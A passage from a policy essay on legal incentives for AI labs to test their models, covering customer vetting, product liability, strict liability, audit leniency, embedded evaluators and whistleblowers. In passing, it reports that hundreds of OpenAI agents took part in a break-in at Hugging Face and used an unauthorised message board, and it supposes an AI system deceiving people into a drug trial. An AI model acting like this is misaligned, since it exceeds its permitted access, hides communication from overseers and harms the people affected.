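| What the lab has to do | What it learns | What it still doesn't know |
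|---|---|---|
| Check identity | The toolmaker's legal name and owners | What the toolmaker sells |
| Ask about purpose | That the toolmaker ranks job applicants, if it answers truthfully | Which employers use the tool, and how |
| Follow up red flags | Why a customer that said "staff scheduling" sends thousands of CVs | Anything that gives no outward sign |
| Make the toolmaker ask its own customers | What kinds of employer use the tool, and for which jobs | Whether the model treats applicants fairly |

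The measure in the second row is worth far more than the one in the first, and costs little. But if the law didn't specify what to ask, a lab could ask which industry a customer was in, record "business software", and learn nothing that might give it a legal duty. A useful rule would make the lab ask whether the customer's product helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

Making the question compulsory would also remove the disadvantage that Colorado's exemption creates for a lab that asks, because its rivals would have to ask too. Labs would then have good reason to lobby for a narrow definition of the uses that count.

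Even with the information in the last row, that forty employers use the tool, a lab would not know the most important thing, which is whether the model marks down CVs with ethnic-minority names. A lab can learn from know-your-customer checks that this is worth testing, but the checks don't ensure that anyone runs the test.

### A reseller with thousands of customers

Now suppose that the toolmaker buys its access from a software platform, which gets it from the lab and resells it to 4,000 small companies. The lab's only customer is the platform, so it can verify the platform's owners, inspect its accounts and visit its offices, and still know nothing about those companies.

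BIS's red flags for exporters include the example of a distributor with no factory that orders equipment for making chips. The distributor can't be the final user, so the seller has to find out who is before going ahead. Not knowing is suspicious in this case because suppliers normally install such equipment or adapt it to the final user, so they would usually know who that was. But companies resell access to language models every day, so a lab could reasonably say that an unknown final user is normal.

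OpenAI deals with the problem in its restricted programmes by forbidding resale. Daybreak customers may not use it for products that serve their own customers, or give third parties access to it. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets the same limit on OpenAI's family of biology models, and adds that the models are not available through Amazon's Bedrock service. According to the security news site Botcrawl, OpenAI limits its cyber models on other companies' platforms because it can see less there about who the user is and what the request is for.

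A ban on resale means that the customer OpenAI has checked is also the user. Such a ban is practical for a few hundred laboratories and security teams, but it would be ruinous as a general rule because companies buy API access mainly to build products for other people.

The alternative is to pass the duty down the chain. The US government did this in a 2026 rule on licences to sell certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register. The buyer has to run "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep out users whom the controls prohibit, because the American exporter can't see who will log in to the buyer's computers. An equivalent clause in a lab's contract would oblige the platform to ask its 4,000 customers what they are building, and to put the same obligation on any that resell.

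Each company in the chain would lose some information. If three companies in a row each properly questioned 90% of their customers, the questions would reach about 73% of the final users. The platform has reasons to do worse, since strict questions may send customers to a competitor, and it may fear that the lab will use the answers to approach its customers directly. It could reasonably send the lab only totals for each type of use and keep the names itself, which the lab or a regulator could request if something went wrong.

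REACH's concession to factories with secret processes would work here too. A toolmaker that didn't want to reveal its business to the lab could run the CV test itself and keep the results for the regulator. For many small toolmakers, telling the lab would be cheaper than running the test.

A lab that passes the duty down to its resellers should remain responsible for it. Otherwise, the lab could avoid knowing who uses its models by collecting a signed promise from every reseller and never reading their reports. It should have to follow up signs that a promise is false, such as a reseller with 4,000 customers reporting no sensitive uses. The export guidance already has the right standard for this.

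### Who would pay for the checks?

Privacy is the most common objection. If labs collected identity documents from all their users, thieves would want to steal the documents, and people could no longer ask a chatbot about an illness or a debt without giving their names. Egan and Heim expected strong resistance from industry to any scheme that required cloud companies to look at customers' data, and designed theirs to work without it. The same approach would work for labs. A rule about products used in hiring would apply to businesses, which already have to give their names to get an invoice. A lab could ask them what they sell without reading any CVs, although checking their answers might require it.

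Small companies and independent researchers have a stronger complaint. OpenAI admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some people doing useful work. Large institutions can get around these safeguards more easily. The programme is for selected institutions with service agreements, and the separate academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only laboratories at American universities and does not include the API. A biologist who is in Nairobi or between jobs may be as trustworthy as the approved users but have no way to apply.

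The banks' record suggests that this would get worse if labs faced heavy penalties for approving the wrong customer. Labs could do what banks did with money-transfer shops and refuse whole groups whose checks cost more than their business brings in. Egan and Heim answer this objection to their own scheme by setting the threshold so high that only a handful of rich developers would meet it. That wouldn't work for biology or hiring, where the risk has little to do with a customer's size. Matching the check to the danger can help. An ordinary business customer would answer one question at sign-up, and only abilities that could assist a mass killing would require a full review. The law could also penalise a lab for not asking rather than for misjudging an honest-looking answer.

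Vetting also gives labs power over other people's work. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend a customer or demand new conditions "in its sole discretion". If a person fails the Daybreak identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the decision or explain it. Secrecy makes some sense, since an explanation could help an impostor. But as these models become necessary for competitive research, a refusal may decide which research group makes a discovery or which security company survives. Labs also increasingly compete in the same fields as their customers. Published criteria and an appeal to someone outside the lab would reduce the problem. Having a government make the decisions would mostly shift the problem, since officials can also favour some applicants over others.

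Published weights are the hardest case because the lab has no customer to check. If strict rules applied only to APIs, companies that disliked the questions could switch to a downloaded model, and labs that disliked asking them would have another reason to publish. Cloud companies could identify customers who rent a lot of computing power to run these models, but the maker of a hiring tool would look like any other small customer. Vetting can still delay access to a dangerous ability for as long as the best closed models stay ahead of the open ones, which is currently a matter of months. For hiring tools built on published weights, requiring the lab to ask would achieve nothing, and a law could require only the toolmaker and the employer to check the tool.

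## What other rules make finding out safer than not looking?

Under know-your-customer rules, a lab can learn who uses its model to rank job applicants, but it still has to decide whether to test the model for bias. To get models tested, lawmakers can make labs pay for harm they didn't know about, be more lenient with labs that test, or have someone else do the testing. Lawmakers can also get deployers and employees to pass on what they see.

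### Paying for harm whether or not the company knew

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product.

Suppose a company uses a lab's model in an app that tells patients how much medicine to take, and the model confuses milligrams with micrograms. A patient who takes the wrong dose has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect hurt her. She doesn't have to prove that anyone knew about the defect or was careless. She can claim the full amount from the app's maker, or from the lab if its model was the defective component, and whichever company pays can try to recover money from the other. The lab's terms can't limit what it owes her. A court would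 consider how the lab presented the model, but also how people could reasonably be expected to use it.

In the testing condition, this raises *s*, the lab's share of the harm, and makes it independent of what the lab knew. The lab still escapes liability if the defect came from the app's design, and it may be able to get the app's maker to promise to cover the lab's losses.

A manufacturer also has a defence if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the 1985 directive and held that the producer's own knowledge is irrelevant if the information was accessible. A lab that never checked whether its model could distinguish milligrams from micrograms could hardly rely on this defence, because the check is obvious and cheap.

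An English case under the 1985 rules shows that ignorance can be of little help to a defendant. In 2001 the High Court ruled in favour of 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products. For part of the period in which they were infected, no screening test could have picked out the infected blood. The court still rejected the defence, because doctors already knew that some donated blood carried the infection.

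The defence does protect a manufacturer when its whole industry shares its ignorance. All labs therefore gain if nobody studies a question, though no lab gains by knowing less than its rivals. OpenAI, for example, said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and a defect that only such a measurement could reveal might count as undiscoverable. EU countries can make manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, but new rules like this must be limited to specific product categories and serve the public interest.

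### What the directive leaves out

The directive would not help most job applicants rejected because of a biased ranking, since it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI after the July break-in. The directive also covers only products that have reached the market or entered service, and a model under test may not have done either.

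A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the applicants. It would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, and the European Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The Commission put it forward in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

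Kokalari's argument is reasonable for companies that would have to comply with both laws. But the AI Act mostly lets regulators fine companies. It does not compensate the people those companies harm, and its rules on hiring tools have not yet taken effect. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, reports that several members of the European Parliament see gaps in the law that leave both businesses and the public without full protection when labs' experiments cause harm.

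Even the Product Liability Directive will take effect unevenly, because each EU country has to write it into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

### How much should a developer have to know?

The Hugging Face break-in prompted similar proposals in the US. In September 2026 senators were considering a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A lab that had never looked for the harm would have little to show the secretary, so the duty would mainly raise *k*, the penalty for not looking.

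At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley compared AI agents to other products and said that if one causes serious damage, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans on the panel put more weight on competing with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to go further than Hawley and adopt strict liability for developers. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

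Under a US senator's bill described in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The developer would therefore have good reason to test for hacking ability, while an operator might be safer if it didn't ask what its agent could do.

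Two other proposals would not require a prosecutor or victim to prove what the company knew. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as an event that kills at least 100 people or destroys $1 billion of property. It would exempt deployers and void any contract that makes them cover the developer's losses. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. A company whose AI caused serious harm would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

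| Proposal | What must someone prove the company knew? | Would not looking protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy, for operators | That the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking | Possibly |
| Hawley and Murphy, for developers | That the agent could hack, or that the developer should have known | Not if a reasonable developer would have looked |
| Slabe's crime | Nothing | No, because the company has to prove its precautions |
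| Future of Life Institute's bill | Nothing | No |

Slabe allowed a defence because a rule that convicts careful and careless labs alike could deter useful work, and because a criminal conviction is meant to express blame. His version would work well against strategic ignorance, since a lab that had skipped its tests would struggle to describe its precautions to a court. But courts would also have to judge what counts as good testing, which the field hasn't settled.

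### When the harm is more than the company can pay

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes the broadest case for strict liability. Weil, a law professor, argues that labs should bear the full cost of the risks they create for other people. A lab need only follow established safety practices under negligence, but under strict liability it would also gain from discovering better ones. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

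Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, doubts that strict liability would always produce knowledge. It forces a company to use what it knows about reducing harm, but if developers don't know any affordable way to reduce it, the liability is only a penalty. In the testing condition, *F* would be larger than *sH*, so the lab would not fix a defect it found and the test would have no legal value. Weil answers that the expected liability would lead labs to fund research into cheaper fixes. That is plausible for a large lab that expects to be in business for years, but less so for a start-up with six months of cash.

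A bigger problem is that no company can pay more than it has. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that damages can't give a company a financial reason to avoid harm beyond the value of the company itself. In the invented example, the harm was 100, and a lab that had to pay for 40% of it did not test. A lab that is liable for all 100 but owns only 40 is in the same position. For very large harms, bankruptcy splits the loss between the lab and its victims, much as a statute might split it between the lab and a deployer.

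Weil would deal with this by charging labs for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. The lab would pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

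Such awards would require a big change in the law. American courts normally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they distrust awards that are many times larger than the victim's loss. Jurors would also have to estimate the odds of an event that has never happened. Weil accepts that this is hard, but points out that any regulator deciding how strict to be must make a similar estimate before there is a failure to learn from. He concedes that the scheme fails if smaller warnings are unlikely to come before catastrophes.

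He would therefore also require labs to buy more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A lab that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover a model, or raise enough money to cover itself, couldn't release it. This requirement could encourage testing more than the damages would, because an insurer can refuse to quote a price until it sees test results. But an insurer's funds are limited too, and it would normally cap its cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer to use regulation for the largest harms and lawsuits to fill the gaps.

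This difficulty is most severe for the Future of Life Institute's bill, because the bill applies strict liability only to catastrophes. It would give a rich lab a strong reason to prevent a $2 billion disaster, but little extra reason to prevent a $2 trillion one.

### Going easier on companies that look

A government can also reduce the penalties for violations that a company finds itself, instead of raising the penalties for ignorance. In 1995 EPA's Audit Policy extended the idea behind the agency's amnesty for unreported chemical studies to most environmental law. EPA waives the punitive part of the fine if a company discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations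 found through monitoring the law already required.

The policy lowers *F*, which includes whatever a discovery costs the company. That alone cannot make testing worthwhile for a company that loses nothing by staying ignorant. In the invented example, a lab liable only for defects it knows about avoids spending 3 on the test and an expected 2 on the repair, so it saves 5 by not testing. Forgiving every fine would not reduce either cost.

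Research on the Audit Policy supports that reasoning. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, so leniency worked best alongside a threat of enforcement. They also found that facilities that reported violations tended to improve afterwards. But when Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those EPA found itself, the self-reported ones were typically minor, such as missing paperwork. Companies may have quietly fixed their worst problems or avoided looking for them.

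Many American states went further and let companies keep audit reports secret or gave them immunity for violations they found. Short and Toffel found that immunity increased reporting. EPA opposed the secrecy laws because they could hide evidence of wrongdoing from regulators and injured neighbours.

Aviation offers protection to individuals. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

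The government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots would not confide in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which removes their names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots who broke the rules in the previous five years. The system has collected more than two million reports. Because pilots choose what to report, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is, and nobody knows how much of the long fall in fatal crashes is due to the system.

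Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators reviewed voluntary reports and FAA data going back to 2011. They found that a helicopter had set off a collision alert in an airliner near the airport at least once a month.

Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a similar protection. A company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The protection also covers violations that a company discovers through feedback from a customer or anyone else, or through an internal review if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing risk.

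The Texas defence adds less protection than it appears to. The law mostly bans AI that someone builds or uses with the *intent* to cause harm, such as unlawful discrimination, and an unequal effect on different groups does not prove intent. A lab that meant no harm was therefore already safe, and a lab doesn't need to run tests to know what it intended. The defence mainly reassures a lab that the attorney general can't use its bad test results against it under this law.

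It also lacks EPA's most important condition: the text of the defence does not require the company to fix what it finds. A lab could discover that its model marks down ethnic-minority names, keep selling it to recruiters, and still claim the defence because it discovered the violation through testing. A judge might well reject that argument, but better drafting would have ruled it out. The law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it has led anyone to test more.

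### Who should pay the auditor?

A lab's own incentive to test matters less if an outsider does the testing, but it then matters a great deal who chooses and pays the outsider. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

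AI labs mostly choose their own evaluators, but outsiders have still told the public things it might not have learned otherwise. Slabe reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part and about 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board.

The two largest arrangements began this autumn. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

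| Who looks | How far they can look | Who controls what the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much as an employee could | METR publishes; Anthropic can't veto a report but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed for each | The assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice | Enough for the required tests | The AI Office gets the lab's report; the public gets a summary at most |

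Anthropic's terms look better for the public, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. If a lab releases a model every few months and asks an evaluator to delay a report by three months, the report may describe a product that customers no longer use. Either company could also decline to renew an agreement, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with it.

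At the Senate hearing, Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, recommended requiring embedded evaluations during both development and internal use. Such a rule would bring Apollo work, but it would also make it harder for a lab to dismiss an evaluator that found too much.

Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. President Trump called their accord "morally binding", according to Roll Call, so it seems to rest more on reputation than on law. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls, so the auditors may start a month before they have a common standard. The companies will hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

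State lawmakers have so far found it easier to require disclosure than audits. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly outside audits. SB 53, signed a year later, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators but, as signed, does not require them to use any. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would add independent audits, according to Slabe.

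None of these arrangements is likely to produce the CV test. The evaluators mostly study dangerous capabilities and models that escape control, and a lab can easily agree to a scope that leaves out hiring.

### Getting news back to the lab

The people who use a hiring tool are often best placed to notice that it is unfair. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk system must monitor how it works. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants can count. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

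The information could still fail to reach the lab. The retailer's provider is the toolmaker, which has to report to the authorities but has no clear duty to tell the lab whose model it used. If the fault lies in the model, other toolmakers will go on selling it to other retailers. The retailer's duty also begins only when it identifies an incident, and a retailer that never compares its shortlists with its applicants will identify very few.

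Article 89 also lets downstream providers, such as toolmakers, complain to the AI Office that the maker of a general-purpose model has broken the Act, for example by supplying inadequate documentation. The complaint has to give facts and name the rule at issue, so it suits a dispute about duties better than a warning about a newly discovered fault. A small company may also hesitate to report a supplier it can't easily replace. Slabe makes a similar observation about Hugging Face, which partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing.

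Employees can report what a company would prefer to keep private. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general law against retaliation has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects only employees who handle the most serious safety incidents, and mainly when they report catastrophic dangers. SB 53 would probably not protect a salesperson who realised that half of a lab's customers were recruiters and reported it.

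Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied how alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where the False Claims Act often rewards whistleblowers, and 14% of those in industries where it does not. The AI laws protect whistleblowers but do not offer them such rewards.

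### When one remedy weakens another

These rules can reinforce or undermine one another. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which a model has a 10% chance of a defect that causes 100 of harm, a test costs 3 and a repair costs 20. It leaves out any commercial reason to test.

| Rule | What the lab does | Lab's expected cost | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Tests and repairs | 5 | 5 |
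| Strict liability, with immunity for any defect the lab's own test finds | Tests but does not repair | 3 | 13 |
| Strict liability, with immunity only if the lab repairs the defect | Tests and repairs | 5 | 5 |
| Strict liability for a lab that can pay only 40 | Does not test | 4 | 10 |
| The same, with an expected penalty of 2 for not testing | Tests and repairs | 5 | 5 |

The second row is the worst, even though the lab tests. The lab pays 3 for a test that only protects it from lawsuits, and the applicants suffer the same harm as if it had done nothing. The Texas defence would have this effect if a state copied it into a strict liability law without adding a duty to repair.

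Immunity that depends on repair seems to add nothing in the table, because strict liability already leads the lab to test. It becomes useful once a model has been on sale for a year. By then, a test can't undo the harm to applicants whom employers have already rejected, and it may give them the evidence they need to sue. A government could encourage the lab to test by waiving fines, as the EPA does, while leaving the applicants free to claim compensation. Those claims would still discourage the lab from testing, so the government would probably also need to penalize it for not looking.

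Whistleblower protection and outside evaluators raise *q*, the chance that a bad result gets out. This can discourage labs from testing when testing is voluntary, as Mark Zuckerberg's email about Meta's research suggests. If the law requires the test, the lab can't avoid a leak by cancelling the research, and an employee who reports a cancelled test exposes the lab to the penalty for not looking.

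Compulsory testing also makes the Product Liability Directive work better. A patient who sues can ask the court to order a lab to hand over relevant evidence. If the lab refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the lab proves otherwise. A lab that ran no tests has no results to hand over, but the court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Skipping a legally required test could therefore help the patient win.

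Labs that pass required tests may reasonably ask for protection from lawsuits, since they did what the government told them to. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures can make this trade but urge caution, because regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the industry's influence. A lab with full protection would also have no legal reason to run tests the regulator didn't require. If the regulator required tests for weapons and hacking but not hiring, the lab could skip the CV test and still be immune.
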